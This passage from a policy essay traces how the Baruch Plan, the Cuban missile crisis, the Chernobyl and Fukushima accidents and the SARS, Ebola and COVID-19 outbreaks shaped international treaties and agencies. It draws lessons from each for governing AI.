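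American officials thought they had time. Many expected their atomic monopoly to last for years, and a Washington joke held that the Russians could not smuggle a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Public attention was also fading, as Downs would have predicted. The Spectator (1946) was already raising concerns in June, ten months after Hiroshima, about how to keep the subject before the public. But fading attention can't have been the main cause of the plan's failure, because the plan was still official American policy when it failed.

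Hiroshima also showed governments how valuable the bomb was. It persuaded scientists and many politicians of the need for international control, but it led Stalin to push for a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. An AI accident could likewise increase both support for control and competition if it revealed that a system was far more capable than rivals had thought. An accident that revealed only that a system was unreliable would give rivals less reason to speed up.

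### An agency founded without a disaster

Part of the Baruch Plan later returned in a weaker form. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and check for diversion to bombs. Summerscales describes the agency as a lesser version of the Authority. It does not own the world's uranium, which turned out to be too common for anyone to control. The Soviet Union at first dismissed Eisenhower's offer as propaganda but joined the agency at its founding.

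No accident prompted the IAEA, and it opened twelve years after Hiroshima, which counts somewhat against Downs. The superpowers could agree on it because its inspectors would mostly visit other countries' civilian reactors, and neither superpower had to open its own arsenal to inspection.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and both countries prepared for war. On October 27 a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island and killed its pilot. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

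The two leaders had struggled to reach each other. Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and before Kennedy's advisers had answered it, a second, harsher one arrived. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

On June 20, 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. The agreement took effect on signature, without waiting for ratification. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

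The hotline is more clearly connected to the crisis than any other agreement that followed, but the idea was older. American and Soviet draft disarmament treaties from early 1962 both provided for rapid communication between heads of state, according to the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, traces the idea to 1954 and calls the crisis the final impetus. Within eight months of the crisis, the two governments had turned a minor clause in their deadlocked drafts into a working agreement.

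### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5, 1963, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its history starts with an accident eight years before the Cuban missile crisis. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, called Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. India's prime minister called within weeks for a halt to testing, and protests spread in many countries.

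Formal talks on a test ban began in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated. They disagreed about inspection. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away but could not easily tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union regarded such inspections as spying. It resumed testing in September 1961.

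In August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a test ban treaty that exempted underground tests and therefore needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused it. Khrushchev accepted a very similar treaty the next summer, so the question is why he changed his mind.

The crisis is a plausible reason Khrushchev agreed to the test ban treaty. He and Kennedy both named a test ban as a next step in the letters they exchanged as the crisis ended. But Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which wanted its own bomb, and both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, which made it easier to stop. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, perhaps by several years, but none of the treaty's contents originated in it. It also left the dispute about inspections unresolved. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, the Americans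 wanted at least seven, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

The crisis had less to do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and not to help others get nuclear weapons. Ireland had proposed such a treaty in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. The main obstacle in the mid-1960s was an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation, which the Soviet Union would not accept. China's first test in 1964 made a treaty more urgent, and the Americans gave up the plan.

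In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other and both gained from keeping additional countries out. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, whereas the NPT preserved the position of both. If this argument is right, the crisis helped by making the danger vivid to leaders already exposed to it, and the United States and China are unlikely to agree on major limits for AI while either expects to win outright.

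### Why limits on arsenals took ten years

Two rivals can install a hotline without giving up any military advantage or revealing anything. An incident channel for AI between the United States and China would be attractive for the same reason. Limits on weapons were less attractive to the Soviet Union, because in 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads and a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told an American negotiator after the crisis that his country would never let itself be treated that way again, and the Soviet Union built missiles rapidly for the rest of the decade. The crisis may therefore have delayed limits on arsenals even as it hastened the test ban.

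By about 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union were near parity in long-range missiles. They could also count each other's launchers by satellite, which largely avoided the dispute over foreign inspectors. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers. Satellites would help less with AI, because they can find a large data centre but cannot show what its operators are training.

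### What has lapsed

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals, took effect in 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, though without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister then said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. There is a precedent for such informal restraint, since both countries kept to the 1972 freeze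 on launchers after it expired in 1977, but either country can now exceed New START's limits without breaking a treaty.

The Trump administration wants a new agreement to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. In February China refused to join disarmament talks and said that the United States and Russia must make cuts first. Gromyko took a similar position in 1946, when the Soviet Union, like China now, was the weaker power.

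On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut first. Putin himself described its aims as modest and compliance as voluntary, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Unless talks follow, the statement is a symbolic response.

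### The five tests

The Baruch Plan never reached the stage at which the tests apply. The later arrangements score as follows:

| Arrangement | Obligations | Standing body | Participation | Use | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Pass | Fail | Partial: France and China never signed | Little, as it provides for no inspections | Pass |
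| NPT, 1968, with IAEA inspections | Partial | Pass, through the IAEA | Partial: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined | Pass | Pass |
| US-Russian limits on long-range weapons, 1972 to 2026 | Mostly, until 2023 | Fail: joint commissions without a permanent staff | Pass for the two largest arsenals | Pass, until inspections stopped | Lasted decades, then lapsed |

The Soviet premier used the hotline in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, and the two governments modernised it in 1971 and 1984. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since China in 1980. The hotline and the ban on atmospheric tests have both outlasted the Soviet Union without a standing body, probably because the hotline needs only technicians and atmospheric tests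 are easy to detect.

Of the treaties that followed the crisis, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes closest to a durable institution, because it needs an organisation to inspect reactors and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to do so. About 190 countries have joined, and most of those without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The five recognised nuclear powers have done much less to fulfil their promise to pursue disarmament, and the treaty gives the IAEA no authority to inspect their arsenals.

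## Three nuclear power accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Three accidents at nuclear power plants have frightened people around the world: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. All three fell within the remit of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed since 1957. Governments adopted no treaty after Three Mile Island, two within five months of Chernobyl, and none after Fukushima, although Fukushima received the same severity rating as Chernobyl. Few other disasters can be compared so closely, because the industry and the agency were the same each time. The comparison is still imperfect, because each accident changed the rules before the next happened.

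### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation and the accident injured nobody, but more than 100,000 people left the area. The accident did no harm in other countries, though it hurt the nuclear industry. Fischer notes in *History of the IAEA* that utilities worldwide ordered eight new plants in 1979 and cancelled fourteen earlier orders.

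Most of the reforms were American. A presidential commission criticised the operators' training and the regulator's complacency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they realised that another accident at one company's plant could close everyone's. INPO inspects its members' plants, rates them and circulates reports of small failures so that others can avoid repeating them. It has no legal power over the utilities, but their chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

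Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, wanted two treaties, one requiring governments to report accidents promptly and another on helping each other afterwards. The agency's Board of Governors rejected both and said clear guidelines would be enough. Canada, France, West Germany and Britain stressed, as they often had before, that each country was responsible for its own nuclear safety. The agency spent the next few years writing the guidelines and had issued them by early 1985.

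The IAEA also began offering safety reviews in 1982. At a government's invitation, a team of foreign experts spends about three weeks at a plant and recommends voluntary improvements. In 1983 the agency opened to all its members an incident reporting system that a group of mostly Western countries had started. According to Fischer, the IAEA had wanted such a system for years but had met resistance because the information was confidential or commercially sensitive. AI companies would probably raise the same objection. The nuclear system nonetheless held 2,522 reports by April 1997.

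Kingdon's model does not fully fit this case. An international agency already existed, its head was an energetic policy entrepreneur, and the two treaties he wanted were not complicated. But governments outside the United States had no damage of their own to explain to voters, and they could learn from the American reforms without signing a treaty.

### Chernobyl

In the early hours of April 26, 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine were testing whether a turbine, as it slowed down, could power essential equipment until the emergency diesel generators started. To keep the test going, they withdrew most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. When the power began to surge, they dropped the rods back in, but a flaw in the rods' design probably made the surge worse. Within seconds the power reached an estimated 100 times its normal level, and two explosions tore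 the reactor open. The reactor had no containment building like the one that had protected the area around Three Mile Island.

At Chernobyl, two workers died from injuries on the night of the accident or soon after, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within three months. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986, and governments moved another 210,000 after 1990. Fischer summarises a 1996 conference that counted about 800 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children. That number has since grown to several thousand. The conference also estimated that radiation would eventually cause about 6,600 fatal cancers among the 7.1 million residents of contaminated areas, compared with 870,000 from other causes, but warned that any such total was very uncertain.

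The world learned of the Chernobyl accident two days late, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation that had not come from their own reactors. Fallout had spread over much of Europe, but most people outside the Soviet Union received small doses. UN scientists calculated that even in the worst-affected European region, the average person would receive about half as much radiation from the accident over 70 years as people normally receive from natural sources in one year.

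Few people outside the Soviet Union were likely to fall ill from Chernobyl's fallout, but their governments still had to decide whether people could drink the milk and eat the vegetables. They set such different limits on contamination that shops in one country could sell strawberries that its neighbours would have rejected. These governments could measure the contamination on their own soil, and nobody doubted where it came from. This suggests that harm across borders doesn't have to be very large to make other governments act, provided they can detect it and know who caused it.

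### How governments agreed two treaties in five months

The IAEA's Board called for two conventions on May 21, less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15 and agreed on both texts, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted them as the Early Notification Convention and the Assistance Convention on September 26, five months after the accident. Fischer calls this a speed record for intergovernmental agreements.

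The International Atomic Energy Agency saved governments a lot of time. The United States and the Soviet Union were both members, so nobody had to negotiate over who would host the talks or which countries to invite. The agency also had nuclear engineers and lawyers on its staff. Its head, Hans Blix, went to Moscow in early May 1986 and became the first foreigner to see the wrecked Chernobyl reactor when he flew over it. AI has no international agency with comparable staff, experience and membership.

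The experts also had earlier texts to work from. The guidelines written after Three Mile Island covered the same two subjects. Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the IAEA had signed an agreement on emergency assistance in 1963, and several European neighbours had agreed to warn each other of accidents, according to a 1989 analysis by the lawyer Berthold Moser, which the Nuclear Energy Agency later republished. Eklund's 1979 campaign for treaties failed, but it left texts that governments could turn into treaties once they wanted them.

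The Soviet government also had reasons to cooperate. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was promoting openness at home, and the two days of silence had embarrassed the country abroad. At a meeting in Vienna in late August, Soviet experts spoke frankly about most of the reactor's defects, although they blamed the operators more than the system they worked in. Belgium told the September conference that the Soviet report had impressed it, according to the IAEA's record of the debate. A government that denied causing the accident would probably have slowed the drafting considerably.

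Governments could act quickly partly because the conventions required so little of them. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to notify the states that an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. The country must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the likely spread. Each member must also keep a contact point available at all times. A government that expects other countries to have accidents too has an obvious reason to want these rules.

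The Assistance Convention requires even less. A country that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

The drafters also made it easy for the treaties to take effect. Each needed the consent of only three states, which could give it simply by signing. The notification convention entered into force on October 27, 1986, a month after its adoption, and the Assistance Convention followed in February 1987. By contrast, a treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft opened for signature in 1980 but needed 21 ratifications, which took almost seven years. Requiring only three states avoids most of the wait, during which Downs's reasoning suggests support can fade, but it doesn't ensure that any particular state joins.

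### What the two conventions left out

The duty to notify applies only if radioactive material may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The country that had the accident is the first to judge this, and it has an interest in deciding that the release was too small to require notification. Governments may also opt out of settling disputes by arbitration or in the International Court of Justice.

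The convention covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons. A government whose warhead leaks "may" notify others but does not have to. Moser considered this omission regrettable but thought the reason was plain, since countries with nuclear weapons would not submit them to international rules. The five recognised nuclear powers did say they would report such accidents voluntarily. A convention on AI incidents would probably have a similar gap, which would matter more because military and civilian AI systems often use the same models.

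Neither convention made reactors safer. An earlier warning would have helped Sweden and Poland protect people from the fallout but would not have prevented the explosion. According to Fischer, accidents in 1975 and 1982 had already revealed major weaknesses in Soviet reactors of this type, and specialists had discovered the flaw in the control rods at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The Soviet authorities did little or nothing in response. The 1986 conventions, like the reorganisation of American emergency management after September 11, addressed a real problem other than the one that had caused the disaster.

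Governments agreed within months to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but compensation took much longer to negotiate. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two existing treaties on liability for nuclear accidents and paid nothing to foreign farmers who lost their crops. In 1988 governments linked the two treaties, so that victims in a country that belonged to one could claim under the other. Raising the amount of compensation was harder. Members of the mainly western European treaty agreed in 2004 that plant operators must cover at least 700 million euros of damage, but the change took effect only in 2022, 36 years after Chernobyl.

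### An operators' club and a convention without penalties

In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled largely on INPO. It held its first meeting in Moscow and based itself in London. Its members inspect each other's plants and exchange reports on failures. Because it consists of companies and other operators, it could include both Soviet and Western plants without a treaty.

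Governments also requested more IAEA safety reviews. The agency sent 6 review teams in 1986 and 11 in 1989, and rich countries, which had mostly not requested reviews before, began to do so. By the end of 1995 the teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries, and all but three of the IAEA's members with working power reactors had received at least one review. The agency and Western governments also helped Eastern European countries find and repair defects in their Soviet-designed reactors. This work addressed the causes of Chernobyl more directly than either convention did, although money for the repairs was short.

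The Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature in September 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. European Community countries had proposed a conference on reactor safety in 1990, and experts drafted the text between 1992 and 1994. Downs would expect governments to create very few new rules or institutions so long after the initial alarm. But the convention counts only partly against his theory, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc had revealed the condition of reactors in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which made the subject newly urgent for western Europe.

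The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which its preamble describes as an "incentive Convention", commits governments to general safety principles, not detailed standards. Members must, for instance, have an independent regulator and assess the safety of their plants. The IAEA had already written dozens of detailed codes and guides, but the drafters did not refer to them because they worried that the treaty would fix standards that engineers would soon want to change. This concern was reasonable, and it would be stronger for AI, where a technical standard can go out of date within a year. Leaving out the codes also suited governments that had refused since 1974 to make them binding.

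The convention works through peer review. About every three years, each member writes a report on how it is meeting its obligations, the other members read it and send questions, and they discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention gives nobody the power to fine a member, suspend it or close its plants. It relies on countries wanting to avoid their peers' criticism for poor safety.

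The members hold most of these discussions in private, which weakens that pressure. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*, based partly on documents released under a freedom of information request, quotes a French envoy who found the secrecy "shocking" in 2005. The same documents show that at the 2008 meeting, other countries criticised Japan for its slow reform of a reporting system that had used falsified inspection data, and urged it to review whether its reactors could withstand earthquakes. Peer review identified weaknesses in Japan three years before Fukushima, but neither the reviewers nor the IAEA could make Japan correct them.

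### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a very large earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled its backup power. Without cooling, three reactor cores melted. About 160,000 people fled the contamination. Radiation killed nobody in the first months, and the Japanese government has since attributed one worker's fatal cancer to it. The evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people.

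Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 7, the top of the International Nuclear Event Scale, which only Chernobyl had reached before. Because the scale stops at 7, the shared rating makes the two accidents look more similar than they were. Early Japanese estimates put Fukushima's radioactive release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, and much of it blew out over the Pacific. Many countries restricted imports of Japanese food, but no other country had to deal with fallout on the scale that much of Europe did in 1986.

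After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by the end of 2022, and Japan shut down all of its plants for safety checks. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan on reactor safety, emergency preparations and the agency's review missions, but the plan was voluntary. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who later became head of the IAEA, said in a statement in the agency's *Summary Report* (2015) that nearly every member of the safety convention with nuclear plants had reassessed, or promised to reassess, whether its plants could withstand extreme events.

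In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid "long-term off-site contamination". Operators of existing plants would have had to look for improvements that served these aims and make them where appropriate. The members voted in April 2014 to hold a conference on the proposal, but the United States and Russia, then in open conflict over Ukraine, worked together against it.

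Bloomberg reported that France's state utility was spending about $13 billion on extra protection for its 59 reactors, including bunkers for emergency power, while American utilities planned to spend about $3 billion on about 100 reactors, mostly on portable equipment. American officials feared that the amendment would make their approach look less safe. Russia exported more reactors than any other country. China and India, which were mostly building new plants, gave the amendment some support. Better protection adds less to the cost of a new plant than to the cost of an old one.

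Another argument against an amendment, which a senior American official gave in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015), was that ratifying it would distract members from full participation in the existing reviews. Some diplomats thought a stricter convention would put off countries already reluctant to submit to peer review. The delay was a real difficulty, since an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the members ratify it, and then binds only those that have done so. With 77 members, 58 would have had to ratify, compared with three for the notification convention. But Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, also pointed to many countries' fear of "massive cost increases" from refitting old plants.

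The conference met on February 9, 2015, and could not agree on the Swiss amendment. Instead, the members adopted by consensus the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. Its aims for new plants are close to the amendment's. Under the declaration, existing plants should have regular safety assessments and any improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". That wording gives governments wide discretion to decide that an expensive refit doesn't qualify.

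Wanner nevertheless called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by the Swiss regulator ENSI. That is generous, but the declaration is more than symbolic because members agreed to report on its principles at their review meetings. The European Union had adopted similar requirements as binding law for its own members in July 2014. Fukushima thus led to a binding rule on reactor design only among countries that already had common institutions able to make one.

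### Why the same rating led to different results

Several things differed between 1986 and 2011, and we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The most obvious difference is that Chernobyl exposed missing rules, whereas notification, assistance and peer review were all in place by the time of Fukushima, so governments could say that the rules existed and needed better implementation. An existing regime can therefore make new law less likely, even when an accident shows that the regime is weak. Grossi described the declaration as a way to keep all members together and avoid a "two speed" system, and members were more cautious because they needed to protect what they already had.

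Cost is probably the better explanation. In 1986 governments promised to notify each other of accidents and answer requests for help. The Swiss amendment would have required owners of old reactors to pay for construction work, and the United States, which has the most reactors, opposed it. The response to Chernobyl supports this explanation, because even after that worse accident, agreements on the costly subjects of liability and reactor safety took far longer than the agreement on notification. Cost also explains why China and India could be more relaxed about the amendment than the United States.

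Timing may have mattered too. The Swiss proposal came 33 months after the tsunami, whereas in 1986 the guidelines were ready before the Chernobyl explosion. If Switzerland had had its text ready in March 2011, the proposal might have got further in the first months of alarm, though I doubt the earlier timing would have changed the American position very much.

### How the conventions have been used

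Brazil made the first request under the Assistance Convention in 1987, the year it took effect. Scavengers in Goiânia had broken open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its radioactive contents, and four people died. Other governments have since asked for help with lost or damaged radiation sources, so the convention has been most useful for small accidents unrelated to power plants.

Experts who visited Japan for the IAEA after Fukushima found that the country had never implemented the agency's convention on cooperation in emergencies, according to AFP's *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*. A rich country with its own specialists may see little need for foreign help and may not want to admit needing it.

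The notification convention has a weaker record. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source and notified nobody. The levels were too low to endanger people in other countries, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists were right. Other governments learned of the release from their own instruments, as they had in 1986, but no such instruments would detect a loss of control inside an AI company's data centre.

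The war in Ukraine tested the 1986 conventions in conditions their drafters had not planned for. In 2022, Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site for five weeks and, in March, seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists both Russia and Ukraine as members. But neither convention forbids a country to attack or occupy a nuclear plant, and the fighting around Zaporizhzhia in 2022 did not cause the kind of release that triggers the duty to notify. If it had, the two governments could have disputed which of them had to notify, because Ukraine owned the plant and Russia controlled it.

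Assistance worked better. When Ukraine asked the IAEA for equipment, other countries supplied some of it through the agency's emergency response network. The agency also stationed staff at Zaporizhzhia from September 2022, after months of bargaining with the Ukrainian and Russian governments, but it relied on its general authority rather than on the treaties.

### The five tests

INPO is a national body, so the tests do not apply to it. WANO is international and has lasted, but its members are operators and they have made no promises to each other's governments. The arrangements between governments score as follows:

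| Arrangement | Obligations | Standing body | Participation | Use | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guidelines and safety reviews after Three Mile Island | Fail, as they are voluntary | Pass, through the IAEA | Pass | Pass for the reviews | Pass |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Partial: narrow and seldom tested | Pass, through the IAEA | Pass | Partial | Pass |
| Assistance Convention, 1986 | Pass, but they are very light | Pass, through the IAEA | Pass | Pass, mostly for small accidents | Pass |
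| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Pass on reporting, partial on safety | Partial: the IAEA serves as its secretariat | Nearly complete | Pass | Pass |
| Vienna Declaration, 2015 | Fail, as it is not binding | None of its own | Pass | Partial, through the safety convention's reviews | Pass so far as reporting goes |

The notification convention has 132 member states, including every country with an operating nuclear power plant. For years Iran was the only country with an operating plant that was not a party to the safety convention. Members of the safety convention still submit reports. In September 2025, Japan submitted the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025) for the tenth review meeting.

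Chernobyl is therefore the only one of the three accidents that led to durable institutions between governments, and all of those institutions depend on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was already 29 years old when the reactor exploded. They score high on participation and survival in large part because the treaties require only a telephone line and a report every three years, so governments have hardly any reason to leave.

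## Pandemics: SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Public health, like nuclear power, had an international agency long before its best-known recent disasters. Governments founded the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948, and three outbreaks have since severely strained its rules on reporting disease. SARS killed fewer than a thousand people, and governments rewrote the rules within about two years. WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused roughly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, yet the treaty governments wrote in response is still not open for signature.

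### SARS and a stalled revision

The International Health Regulations are binding rules meant to stop diseases from spreading between countries while disrupting travel and trade no more than necessary. By the 1990s they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO depended on official reports, and governments often did not report outbreaks because other countries punished those that did. When India reported plague in 1994, for example, several countries cancelled flights and blocked Indian goods. WHO's members asked for a revision of the Regulations in 1995, but eight years later they still had not agreed on a text.

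SARS, a lung disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials treated the outbreak as a secret, and WHO heard rumours of it before China officially reported it in February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO advised travellers to avoid several affected places, including Toronto, although the International Health Regulations gave it no clear power to do so. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 8,000 people fell ill and more than 770 died.

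In May 2003, before the SARS epidemic was over, WHO's members endorsed the use of unofficial reports and set up a group of governments to finish revising the International Health Regulations. Avian influenza, which was killing people in south-east Asia by early 2004, helped to maintain pressure for the revision. The members adopted the new Regulations in May 2005.

The 2005 Regulations replaced the short list of diseases with a general duty to report, which also covers diseases that nobody has identified yet. A government that detects an unusual outbreak must assess within 48 hours whether its effects are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

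WHO may also use reports from doctors, journalists and other governments. It can ask the country concerned to confirm them, and if that country refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with everyone else, so a government gains less by hiding an outbreak. An AI agency with the same power could act on a warning from a company's staff or outside researchers without waiting for a government to admit that anything had happened.

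After hearing a committee of experts, the head of WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", even if the affected country objects. The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO then issues recommendations on travel and trade, but governments may ignore them.

The Regulations also avoided a long wait for ratification and entered into force in June 2007. WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on every member that does not reject them by a deadline, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the governments that act to join it.

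This case supports Kingdon's model better than most. WHO's secretariat was already sponsoring the revision, but governments showed little urgency until SARS reached Hong Kong and Toronto. SARS alone would probably have produced a narrower text, because the officials who finished the revision in two years could draw on eight years of earlier work.

### Ebola and the limits of the Regulations

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Guinea reported it in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8. WHO officials hesitated partly because they did not want to antagonise the affected governments or damage their economies.

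The epidemic also showed that many governments had not met their obligations under the Regulations. Every country had been given until 2012, with possible extensions, to build basic systems for detecting and containing disease. By 2014 only about a third said they had done so. Dozens of countries also imposed travel restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice. Canada and Australia, both rich countries with good hospitals, stopped issuing visas to people from the affected region. Restrictions like these had discouraged honest reporting in the 1990s by punishing countries that disclosed outbreaks, and the Regulations set no penalty for imposing them.

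Several international panels reviewed the failures in 2015 and 2016. Governments responded mostly with money and new programmes. WHO got an emergency fund in 2015 and a larger emergencies department in 2016, and it began organising voluntary outside evaluations of countries' preparations. In 2017 governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which later helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines. Governments did not add penalties to the Regulations or make the evaluations compulsory.

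One of the new funds did badly. The World Bank sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if an epidemic met certain conditions, and that money would go to poor countries. The conditions were so strict that the bonds paid out nothing for a large Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. They paid out for COVID-19 only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world, and the Bank dropped its plans to issue more.

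### Whether COVID-19 was a focusing event

DeLeo and colleagues, including Thomas Birkland, asked whether COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They counted how often the New York Times and the Congressional Record, the official account of US congressional debates, mentioned COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza and swine influenza. Their data covered 103 quarters, from the beginning of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then used regression models to relate these counts to the number of human cases of each disease.

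An increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with nearly 70 per cent more entries in the Congressional Record and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. SARS was the only other disease with a statistically significant effect on both, and its effects were much smaller. These percentages come straight from the models' coefficients, which tends to understate large effects in models of this type, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The results also show that attention does not rise in proportion to harm. An increase of one standard deviation in avian influenza cases, only about eight, went with 32 per cent more entries in the Congressional Record.

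DeLeo and colleagues then compared COVID-19 with each part of the classic definition of a focusing event. It was rare and harmful, but its harm was not concentrated in one place or group. It was not sudden either, because China reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. American health officials were preparing in the first week of January, weeks before most of the public paid attention. They concluded that COVID-19 dominated the agenda as a focusing event would but does not meet the definition.

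Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none was designed to prevent another pandemic. One paper suggests that a long crisis opens several policy windows, but that governments use them mainly to relieve suffering. It predicted that Congress would reform public health once the pandemic receded. In December 2022, Congress passed a modest law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The Trump administration left the office almost without staff in 2025.

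The study covers one country and only nine months of COVID-19, so it can't show how governments respond to long crises in general. It also predicted little policy learning from fast, short outbreaks such as SARS, because these soon drop off the agenda. That may be true of Congress, but at WHO, SARS led to a more important reform than Ebola or COVID-19 did, probably because the revision was already under discussion.

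### A treaty five years after the outbreak

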